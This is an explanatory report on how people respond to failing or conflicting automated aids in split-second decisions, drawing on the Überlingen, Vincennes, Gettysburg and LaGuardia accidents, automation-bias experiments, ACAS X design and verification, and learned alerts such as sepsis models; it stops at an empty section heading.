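People who can overrule a machine still have to recognise that it has failed, perhaps after it has worked for years. They may also find that another source contradicts the aid, or misread a correct display under stress. Sensors and data links may fail while everyone believes they are working, as when interference caused the Patriot system to register a missile that did not exist. An alert that people are counting on may never come. Accident investigations are the main evidence on how people respond to each of these problems in real operations.

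### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations and noticed the conflict late. The timeline comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

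| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic | |
| 36 | Pilot begins to descend; TCAS: "Climb, climb" | TCAS: "Descend, descend"; pilot responds within about 2 seconds |
| 33 | Copilot points out that TCAS says "climb"; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
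| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction, then gives the wrong position for the Boeing | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "Increase descent"; pilot descends faster |
| 13 | | Crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS: "Increase climb"; copilot objects again; the descent continues | |

All 71 people died after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. They would probably have survived if both crews had followed the same source, whichever it was. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened, and the two TCAS advisories were compatible with each other.

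The Tupolev crew had no clear rule for what to do when a controller contradicted TCAS. Their manual prohibited manoeuvring against a resolution advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. They had learned about TCAS in a classroom but never practised with it in a simulator. Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, and this is now the rule. A controller cannot safely overrule TCAS without knowing which advisories both crews have received. The Zurich controller's screen could not have shown the Boeing descending until 16 seconds after its advisory.

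When TCAS advised the crew to climb, they had already seen the other aircraft, heard from a controller who was evidently aware of it, and begun to descend, so the advice may have stood out less to them than it does in hindsight. BFU believes that they would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. That is plausible, but the recordings cannot prove it. They also cannot show whether the two pilots weighed the conflicting instructions or simply kept descending.

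### A correct display on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The airliner was 27 minutes late and in the air for about seven minutes. An operator on the ship linked it to a military identification code that probably came from another aircraft, and the crew labelled it an F-14 fighter. The ship broadcast warnings and received no reply. One officer said that it might be a commercial aircraft.

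Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Towards the end of that time, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. But the ship's recordings show that it was climbing, as Aegis had indicated. The Vincennes fired when the airliner was about 10 nautical miles away, killing all 290 people on board.

The navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, attributed the false reports largely to stress and the expectation of an attack. Another explanation is that crew members looked up the airliner's altitude using an outdated identification number. The system had given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to a US aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have read the US aircraft's altitude. The recordings show what data the computers received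 but not which figures each person looked at, so they can't be used to determine how much of the error was due to stress and how much to the system's design.

The display also showed altitude only as a number, so a sailor had to read it twice and remember the first figure to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. In 1990, partly in response to the shootdown, the navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its prototype display plotted each aircraft's recent height and speed and listed the evidence for and against its being a threat. In simulator tests, experienced officers who had the display needed less discussion to establish basic facts. With altitude plotted, the crew would not have had to remember a number during a gun battle, but the tests involved few officers, and nobody can say whether the display would have changed Rogers's decision.

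### Faulty identification on the USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 December 2024, the USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from the Houthi movement in Yemen. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the Gettysburg fired a missile at a US Navy fighter returning to the carrier, and soon afterwards it fired one at another. The first fighter's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile narrowly missed.

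The navy released its investigation in December 2025. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly forces, had been down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The ship's identification friend or foe system (IFF), which queries an aircraft's transponder, had been failing intermittently for weeks. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems too.

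The people on duty did not know the IFF was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had just taken over, and that they should have known from "multiple data points" that the aircraft were friendly. They believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and when the two fighters appeared as "unknown", the team took them for anti-ship missiles.

An invented example shows why it matters to know whether the equipment is working. Suppose nine in ten approaching contacts are friendly aircraft and the rest are missiles, which never answer the IFF. If a working IFF fails to get an answer from 2% of friendly aircraft, a contact that does not answer has an 85% chance of being a missile. If a faulty IFF fails to get an answer from 60% of them, the chance is only 16%, though the screen looks the same.

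A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers 10 nautical miles in about a minute, so a crew that believes one is coming has little time to check. There was more time to limit the damage after the first shot, when a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us". Seck reports that the battle watch captain still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

Investigators of the shootdown emphasised that the Gettysburg had worked with the rest of the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. A planned ten-day exercise had been cut to two days. The published causes do not include fatigue, although investigators did blame fatigue for the carrier's collision with a merchant ship two months later, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

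The investigation found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. It also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. In the finding quoted by TWZ, investigators judged the decision against all the information available to the captain and concluded that he could have understood and reduced the problems with both equipment and training. But they also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The finding therefore criticizes how the ship prepared more strongly than what he did in the last minute. It cannot show how often crews with equally poor information fired at real missiles and were praised for it.

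### The alert that never came at LaGuardia

Shortly before midnight on 22 March 2026, an Air Canada regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway. Both pilots died. The control tower's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, should alert controllers to such conflicts, but it gave no alert. The approximate timeline comes from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026).

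| Seconds left | Aircraft | Truck and tower |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.2 nautical miles from the crossing | Red lights at the runway entrance come on; the truck is waiting |
| 20 | 130 feet above the ground | Controller clears the truck to cross |
| 17 | 87 feet above the ground | Truck starts moving |
| 12 | Over the runway | Controller tells the truck to stop; it keeps accelerating |
| 7 | Touches down | Truck passes the line where vehicles hold, at 24 mph |
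| 4 | Starts braking | Controller tells the truck to stop again; it is just over 100 feet from the runway, at 29 mph |
| 3 | Still braking | Red lights go out, as designed |

ASDE-X was working, and technicians had done its weekly maintenance the day before. But seven emergency vehicles were waiting close together, and none had a transponder. Their radar echoes merged and separated, so the system could not track them reliably and displayed only two. Without a track for the truck, it could not predict a collision and gave no alert. The controller could not tell from the lack of an alert whether the runway was empty.

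It is uncertain whether an alert would have prevented the crash. The controller first said "stop" about eight seconds after clearing the truck, so an alert between the two could have warned the driver less than about eight seconds earlier. At the first "stop", the truck was moving at about 10 knots and was roughly 400 feet from the runway, so it could easily have stopped. By the second instruction, a driver with a 1.5-second reaction and braking of 5 m/s² would have needed about 120 feet, slightly more than was left. Two days after the crash, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the head of the NTSB had said investigators needed to do more work on the question. LaGuardia's emergency vehicles now carry trackers, according to Fortune (2026).

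The Zurich controller in 2002 had also lost an alert without knowing it. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode that removed the visual conflict warning. BFU calculated that this warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. An audible warning sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alert but could not reach Zurich by phone. BFU recommended that workstations indicate when the conflict alert is unavailable and that the audible warning continue until someone acknowledges it.

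That remedy works when a system is switched off. The problem at LaGuardia was harder because the system was on but could not detect part of what it was supposed to monitor. An aid can help by displaying where its tracking is poor, so that people know the lack of a warning there does not mean there is no danger.

### Deciding in advance which source wins

A fixed priority rule saves people from having to judge between two sources when they have seconds to act. If delay is as harmful as a wrong choice, the rule does better than case-by-case judgement when

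*chance that the preferred source is right in a disagreement > chance that the person picks the right source × chance of deciding in time*

Suppose TCAS is right in 85% of its disagreements with controllers. A crew that judged each case itself might choose the right source in 95% of the cases it decided in time. If it decided in time in only 80% of cases, it would succeed in 76% overall, so it should follow the rule of always obeying TCAS. When two crews have to act together, the rule also lets each crew predict what the other will do.

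The rule needs very few exceptions, and everyone needs to know them. For resolution advisories, EUROCONTROL's only exceptions were fundamentals such as avoiding terrain, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Every manual also needs to give the same order of priority, which the Tupolev's manual did not.

Pilots do not always follow an automated warning, even when the rule is clear. In a EUROCONTROL survey of 3,800 pilots, described in SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, crews had not followed an estimated 11% of resolution advisories over the five years to 2017. In 45% of those cases, the reason was that the pilots could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. About 38% of the cases may have been legitimate, for example because the advisory ended before anyone could respond. That leaves roughly 7% of all advisories disregarded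 without a valid reason. The survey was voluntary and relied on memory, so these figures are approximate.

The Überlingen conflict has also recurred. In June 2011, two experienced pilots over Switzerland received a "climb" advisory but followed a controller's instruction to descend. They passed another aircraft with 50 feet of vertical and 0.6 nautical miles of horizontal separation. The investigation could not explain why they had followed the controller. At LaGuardia, too, a rule covered the conflict. FAA guidance tells drivers to stop at red runway entrance lights even if a controller has cleared them to cross. The lights were on when the truck began to move and stayed on until it had almost reached the runway.

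The sources that could have identified the fighters for the Gettysburg were missing or unreliable, so a rule to always trust one source over the others would not have helped. A crew in that position needs a default for when information is missing. One option is to treat "unknown" as "not yet identified" whenever the IFF is in doubt, and to require one positive sign of hostility before firing. The drawback is that some real missiles would get closer to the ship before it fired.

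### Giving someone the job of objecting

In all four cases, somebody had the right information or raised an objection, but the action went ahead. The Tupolev's copilot spoke up twice, but he had no official role on that flight. An officer on the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft was commercial. At LaGuardia, the driver of another emergency vehicle saw the jet and called "stop stop stop" on the radio. A firefighter in the truck heard those words on the tower's frequency but did not know whom they were for. By the time he heard "Truck 1" and realised they were for his truck, it had entered the runway.

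On the Gettysburg, one operator apparently recognised a fighter from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. The report then got stuck in the computer system, according to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. This blog account is weaker evidence than the official findings, but those also mention a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025).

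An objection that works prevents the accident and leaves nothing to investigate, so these cases do not show that objections usually fail. They do suggest what an objector needs. One named person should have the task of objecting, with a source of information other than the display the decision-maker is using. The objection should be a short phrase that says who must do what, such as "Truck 1, stop". The other person should then have to pause the action, if pausing is safe. In a cockpit with five seconds to start a climb, a pause is not safe, so the second pilot should enforce the priority rule, "Follow TCAS".

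### What meeting a failure changes

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch studied how experience with an aid affects whether people catch its mistakes. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an aid diagnosed the fault, and the students could check the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings before ordering a repair.

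In the first experiment, 42 students had an aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The researchers had told them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis, but 18 students (43%) still followed the wrong one. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, only one misdiagnosed the same fault. The results did not differ significantly between aids that only diagnosed the fault, aids that also recommended actions, and aids that carried out the actions once the student had agreed.

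Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see the mistake, a failure the researchers call "looking but not seeing". These students spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down.

The second experiment tested whether an earlier failure would help. In it, 88 students used the most automated version of the aid, which failed at the end of the session after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. For half of them, it had also failed once at the start. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

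| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One earlier failure therefore cut these errors by about three-quarters, a statistically significant difference. It also led students to check more thoroughly. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for those who had not seen the aid fail.

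The results give less support to the idea that a long run of success builds automation bias. Students' trust rose as the aid kept working, but those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than those who had seen 5. The researchers acknowledge that a few hours in a laboratory cannot reproduce years of using a reliable aid, so the session may have been too short to show an effect.

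Telling people that an aid can fail evidently prepares them much less well than letting them see it fail. But the students in the first experiment took an average of 21 to 28 seconds to identify a fault with the aid's help, which gave them time to open several readings. Someone with five seconds cannot respond to a failure by checking more. Practice with a failing aid might even do harm where the rule is to obey at once, because it could teach pilots to hesitate over a correct resolution advisory.

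People should therefore practise the response that the organisation wants. Where they have time to check, trainers can plant wrong advice and ask afterwards what the readings showed, which would reveal anyone who looked at the readings without taking them in. Trainers can also have a simulated controller contradict a correct TCAS advisory, so that crews practise obeying the advisory. They should reproduce all the symptoms of a failure together, since Boeing gained false confidence from test pilots who faced only one symptom of the 737 MAX's fault.

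Surprise in training also seems to help. According to SKYbrary, pilots in the EUROCONTROL survey tended to react better to real resolution advisories if they had not been warned before the ones in training. The survey cannot establish that the surprise caused the better reactions, because airlines that train this way may differ in other respects. Crossing manoeuvres are less common but may be more demanding, and training covered them only around 30% of the time.

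### How long the training lasts

Manzey's second experiment followed its longer groups for four half-hour blocks. The students' trust in the aid recovered slowly after the early failure, but their checking stayed thorough until the end. A trust questionnaire would therefore have given the false impression that the lesson was wearing off. The two errors after 20 correct diagnoses, compared with none after 5, could mean some protection was fading, but they are too few to tell.

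The experiment shows that the effect of one failure can last about two hours, but not whether it lasts until the next annual simulator session. In the pilot survey, about 5% of the pilots involved in an advisory that was not followed had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Without the same figure for pilots who did follow their advisories, this cannot be used to judge how fast training fades.

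An organisation can find out how often staff should repeat the practice by testing one trained group with an unannounced failure after one month, another after three months and a third after six. It would need about 75 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5% back to 20%. A small operator cannot do that alone, so it would have to pool results with others or repeat the practice often without knowing the best interval.

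## Replacing fixed alert rules with optimised or learned ones

A better rule for when to alert would prevent some of the mistakes that training prepares people for. Engineers wrote the TCAS logic by hand over many years, and *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, 2010) reported that it contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". Computers can now produce alert rules, either by optimising them against a mathematical model of the hazard or by fitting them to recorded examples. ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, uses optimisation, while many newer alerts in cars and hospitals use rules fitted to data.

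### How ACAS X computes an advisory

TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the aircraft would soon come close on those paths, it models a standard climb and a standard descent and picks the direction that gives more separation. ACAS X instead looks up the best advisory in a large table. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how a computer fills in that table long before the flight.

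The calculation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. Each state describes the encounter at one moment, including the positions and speeds of the aircraft. The actions are to issue one of the possible advisories or no advisory. For every state and action, a model gives the probability of each possible next state, allowing for aircraft that change course and pilots who respond late. Near-collisions carry a large penalty and advisories a small one, with extra penalties for reversing or strengthening an advisory.

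Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision:

*cost of an action = its immediate cost + sum over next states of (probability × lowest cost from that state)*

In an invented example, altitude is divided into levels, and being at the other aircraft's level at the last moment costs 100. Each second of a climb advisory costs 1. Without an advisory, the aircraft has an 80% chance of staying at its level, a 10% chance of drifting up one level and a 10% chance of drifting down one. With a climb advisory, it has an 80% chance of rising one level and a 20% chance of staying where it is because the pilot has not responded. The table shows the costs when the aircraft is one level above the other aircraft.

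| Seconds left | Cost of no advisory | Cost of "climb" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | Climb |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.2 | Climb |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.32 | Climb |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.42 | Wait |

With one second left, the lowest cost is 21 at the other aircraft's level, 1 at one level above it and 0 at two levels above. With two seconds left, giving no advisory leads to these levels with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so its expected cost is 0.1 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 2.9. With four seconds left, waiting has a slightly lower expected cost than giving an advisory, because the danger may pass without one. The time at which the advisory starts follows from the probabilities and costs, without anyone choosing it.

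The real problem needs as many as 10 million states, but in 2012 a desktop computer could solve it in about 10 minutes. The resulting table took up about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates the state and the uncertainty in that estimate once a second, then looks up the advisory in the table.

Some of the computed behaviour surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to wait to see which one ends up higher before issuing an advisory, which TCAS does not do. An early advisory may send the pilot the wrong way.

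The optimised rule also depends on how pilots are assumed to respond. If every pilot were assumed to take exactly 5 seconds to respond, the rule would not give an advisory in the last 5 seconds, because it would be useless. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that safety can suffer when real pilots don't respond as such a fixed model assumes. The ACAS X calculation therefore gives some probability to a wide range of delays.

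Engineers use recorded flights to build and test their models of the airspace. The computer then derives the advisories in the tables from a model and a set of penalties for unwanted outcomes, not from examples of good and bad advisories. The Air Current, an aviation news site, is therefore misleading when it describes the tables as a product of machine learning. Even an exact optimisation can produce a poor rule if the model leaves something out. People also have to set the penalties, and the ACAS X team adjusted the logic over six rounds of simulation before it was satisfied with the balance between safety and needless advisories.

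### ACAS X against TCAS

In that early simulation work, ACAS X cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by about 46% compared with TCAS. It also gave 56% fewer advisories when two aircraft were deliberately flying level 500 feet apart. That situation produced about half of the TCAS advisories recorded in the United States. But ACAS X gave over a third more advisories than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, because the model did not include that procedure. A variant, ACAS Xo, is meant to handle such approaches.

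The most thorough European comparison is EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), which tested ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. Its simulated encounters represented about 30 billion flight hours. The safety benefit was 16% to 24% greater than with TCAS when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% greater when one pilot did not, as happened in the Überlingen accident. ACAS Xa also gave about 60% fewer resolution advisories than TCAS.

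TCAS did better than ACAS Xa on some measures. It gave a resolution advisory in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS Xa. The difference came from aircraft converging very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no harm from it. In 104 encounters, ACAS Xa failed to give a traffic advisory at least five seconds before the resolution advisory, compared with 71 for TCAS. Crews have less time to prepare in such encounters, so EUROCONTROL recommended that training cover them.

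These results depend on how the simulated pilots behave. EUROCONTROL used a standard pilot and one who never responds, and *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023) points out that validation studies have mostly used deterministic simulations, in which the outcome of an encounter does not vary by chance. Real pilots may also reject an advisory that is optimal in the model. In a NASA study of the helicopter version, Rorie (2023) found that pilots failed to comply fully with 10% to 18% of resolution advisories in most conditions, but with 40% in one hovering condition, where the system issued advisories to descend when pilots were already low.

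There are no results from airline service. European rules already allow ACAS Xa, and the FAA approved a standard for it in 2020, but AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reported in June that no airline was using it. In the United States only entirely new aircraft designs have to carry it, so a product manager at one manufacturer expects it to enter service between 2035 and 2040. Congress could bring that forward. A deal that congressional leaders announced on 7 December 2026 would have the FAA draw up a plan for advancing ACAS X, according to Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*. Neither chamber has voted on the deal.

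The pressure for change comes from the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The airliner's TCAS gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory, because TCAS suppresses those near the ground. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) presents accident investigators' simulations in which its successor, ACAS Xa, gave the traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier. ACAS Xa would still have given no resolution advisory, because its designers kept TCAS's altitude limits. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet above the ground, the simulated risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. Changing this fixed rule would therefore have helped much more than improving the logic.

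### Neural-network versions and what can be proved about them

Tables grow quickly as designers add detail to the state. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, can advise turns, and an early prototype needed a table of more than 2 gigabytes. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) trained neural networks to reproduce the numbers in such a table, using about a thousandth of the storage. The networks learned from the table rather than from flights, so at best they copy its rule. They can also make errors between or near the points they trained on, and nobody can find these errors by reading the networks' parameters.

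Formal verification searches for such errors mathematically instead of by testing samples. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied it to the prototype. They wrote a requirement as a set of inequalities, such as "if the other aircraft is within these distances and angles, the network must not give the all-clear". A solver then looked for any input that satisfied the conditions but broke the requirement. If none exists, the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in that region, which sampling could not establish.

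Each network in the prototype had 300 units that output the larger of their input and zero. If the solver fixes which units are at zero, the network becomes a linear formula that is easy to check. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try, so Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. It proved many of the requirements, but it also found an input for which one network switched to a new advisory when it should have kept advising a weak left turn or given the all-clear.

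Such a proof covers only the stated requirement. The network may satisfy every inequality and still issue a series of individually reasonable advisories that leads two aircraft into a collision. Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and another aircraft that flies straight, they found starting positions from which the networks allowed a collision. Those networks were a research prototype, so the finding does not apply to the approved ACAS X tables.

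Verification also does not check whether the inputs are accurate. If a faulty altitude reading lies inside the verified region, the network will respond as proved, but for the wrong altitude. The method works best with a few physically meaningful inputs, such as distance and speed. For a camera-based alert, an engineer would have to define "a pedestrian is ahead" as a condition on millions of pixel values, and nobody has a complete definition.

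### Alerts fitted to data

Camera-based alerts are therefore usually learned from examples. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) describes a collision-prediction model that Nexar, a dashcam company, trained on recordings from its customers' cars. The public version learned from about 1,500 clips and the private one from about 40,000. For clips that ended in a collision or near miss, people marked the moment when the danger first became predictable. The model learned to give high scores to footage after that moment and low scores to normal driving.

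Earlier datasets included many crashes between other vehicles, so a model trained on them may learn to detect any accident in view and alert the driver to crashes that pose no threat. Goldshmidt and colleagues relabelled several datasets to separate these crashes from those involving the driver's own vehicle, and their model outperformed a conventional forward-collision system on recorded footage. This result does not show that drivers would brake sooner or crash less often.

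Learned alerts have a longer record in hospitals. Epic, a large US supplier of medical records software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors have hours to treat sepsis, but a busy doctor may accept or dismiss the alert in seconds. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the original version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At a threshold within the supplier's recommended range, the model alerted on 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

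One difficulty is that the records reflect doctors' own suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, and the order becomes a clue for a model. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the problem, and the model they tested then did about as well as chance. A buyer therefore needs to know how well an alert works before staff have noticed anything.

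### Turning a score into a threshold

A learned model usually gives a score between 0 and 1, which is easy to mistake for a probability. The model is calibrated if its scores match how often the events occur, so that danger is present in 80% of the cases that score 0.8. An evaluator can check this by grouping cases with similar scores and counting the dangerous ones in each group. Calibration does not guarantee sensitivity. A model that gave every encounter the average risk would be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless as an alert because it could not distinguish dangerous encounters from safe ones.

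Scores often lose their calibration when the model leaves the laboratory, because developers deliberately include many more dangerous cases than people meet in practice. Half of the clips in Nexar's public training set show a collision or near miss. Suppose a model is calibrated on such a set and then goes into cars where 1 encounter in 1,000 is dangerous. If the dangerous and safe encounters otherwise resemble those in training, its scores need this correction:

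*real odds = odds from the score × (odds of danger on the road / odds of danger in training)*

A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying 4 by 1/999 gives a real probability of about 0.4%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should alert only when the real probability is at least 1%, so it should not alert here. The raw score has to reach about 0.91 before the real probability is 1%. A designer who applied the 1% threshold to the raw score would alert drivers in many safe encounters.

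A model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in particular conditions. If events with a score of 0.8 occur 95% of the time by day and 50% of the time at night, and two-thirds of the cases are by day, the model looks perfectly calibrated overall, even though it understates the danger by day and overstates it at night. Evaluators should therefore check calibration separately for each condition of use, as well as near the threshold, where a small error changes what the aid does.

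### Inputs unlike those the designers used

A rule that is better at telling real threats from harmless situations can give fewer false alarms for the same number of misses, as the move from TCAS to ACAS X illustrates. That advantage lasts only while the aid operates in conditions similar to those used to build it.

The Covid-19 pandemic suddenly brought hospitals many patients with signs that Epic's sepsis model associated with sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%, although nobody had changed the model. The University of Michigan switched off the model's alerts in April 2020.

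Optimised rules have a similar weakness. EUROCONTROL built its encounters mainly from traffic recorded in 2015 and 2016 and did not model future operations, so it recommended monitoring ACAS Xa once it enters service. But engineers can read the assumptions of ACAS X in its model, as they did when they traced the extra advisories on parallel approaches to a missing procedure. With a model fitted to video, they may not discover what it depends on until it fails.

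Hand-written rules also fail on unfamiliar inputs, as Patriot's did. But a learned model can give a high score to an input unlike any in its training data, so a high score does not rule out this kind of failure. Designers can add a separate check for unusual inputs and show the person when the aid cannot judge the situation. The check will miss some cases and flag some harmless ones, so it needs its own threshold.

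### Updates that change familiar behaviour

Manufacturers can replace a learned model or an optimised table without changing the rest of the software. Kochenderfer and colleagues count this as an advantage of ACAS X, because an airline could update it by loading a new table. But a new table or model can also change the aid's behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update.

A higher average accuracy does not rule this out. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed measuring how much of the old model's correct behaviour survives:

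*compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right*

Suppose the old version of an aid is right in 900 of 1,000 test cases and the new version in 950. If the new version's 50 errors are all in cases that the old one got right, it still gets 850 of those 900 cases right, so compatibility is 850 ÷ 900, or 94%. The aid has improved, but all its errors are now in situations where people have learned to depend on it. In experiments, such an update could make the person and the aid perform worse together. Someone with five seconds to act is especially at risk because they have no time to notice that the aid now behaves differently.

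An update can also be necessary. Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022 and, as the health news site STAT reported, began advising hospitals to fit it to their own patients before using it. The Michigan results therefore can't show how well the revised version will work. Hospitals that do so may also get different alerts from the same product, so each has to test its own version. US regulators now let makers of medical devices describe planned changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass, so that not every update needs a new approval. Buyers of aids for decisions made in seconds could ask for the same description of changes and tests, along with a list of test cases whose outcome has changed.

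### Computing time comes out of the person's seconds

Looking up a number in a table takes almost no time, but large models take longer to run. In the earlier example of a car travelling at 30 m/s towards an obstacle 90 metres ahead, the driver had 0.86 seconds to start braking if the alert came at once. If a model takes half a second to analyse the video, the driver has only 0.36 seconds, which is too little for almost anyone. The model would have to detect the danger half a second sooner than a simple rule to give the driver the same amount of time.

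Large language models, which generate text piece by piece, have a delay that grows with the length of the answer:

*delay = time to the first piece of text + number of pieces / pieces per second*

Suppose a model on a remote server takes 0.5 seconds to start answering and then produces 100 pieces of text a second. A four-piece warning is complete after 0.54 seconds. If the model first writes 300 pieces of reasoning, the warning is complete after about 3.5 seconds, half a second after the car has hit the obstacle. An airliner that started its climb 3.5 seconds late, at the rate TCAS requires, would lose almost 90 feet of separation. A poor connection could make the delay much longer.

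Models built for the task can be much faster. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports a 99-millisecond delay in road tests of a driving model that combines a language model's reasoning with a planned path. A car at 30 m/s travels about 3 metres in that time. Such a model can therefore be fast enough for decisions made in seconds, at least when it runs in the vehicle and keeps its reasoning short. But this model plans the car's own movements, so its speed doesn't show that a person could read or hear its reasons in time.

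For an alert, the slowest responses matter more than the average, just as they do for people. A specification should state the longest permitted delay between the sensor reading and the alert sounding in the cockpit or car, measured while the computer is busy with its other work. It should also require a simpler rule that runs alongside the model and issues alerts by itself if the model misses the deadline. Slower models are better suited to the minutes before an emergency, when they could show a crew which runway or stretch of road deserves attention.

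## Predicting how people treat recommendations from learned models

A learned model that answers in time still helps only if people follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Judging which is the case is harder than with a simple alarm, because a good model makes fewer errors for people to learn from and they usually cannot see its reasons. A driver may learn that a simple collision alert gives false alarms for parked cars on a bend, but a model that scores video may fail on one scene and succeed on another that looks the same to the driver.

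### Too little practice at spotting errors

Suppose someone handles 1,000 recommendations a year. If the aid is wrong 10% of the time, that person sees about two errors a week and can learn what they look like. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, the person sees about one a year, and the next one may look quite different. If the aid gives no reasons for a recommendation, the person can check it only by doing the task themselves, which they cannot do in five seconds.

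There is some evidence that accuracy makes people less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people accepted more mistakes from consistently accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varied. But a longer run of correct diagnoses did not have this effect in Manzey's life-support experiment.

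People can miss a model's errors even when those errors are common. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

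### Why a better aid can still reduce harm

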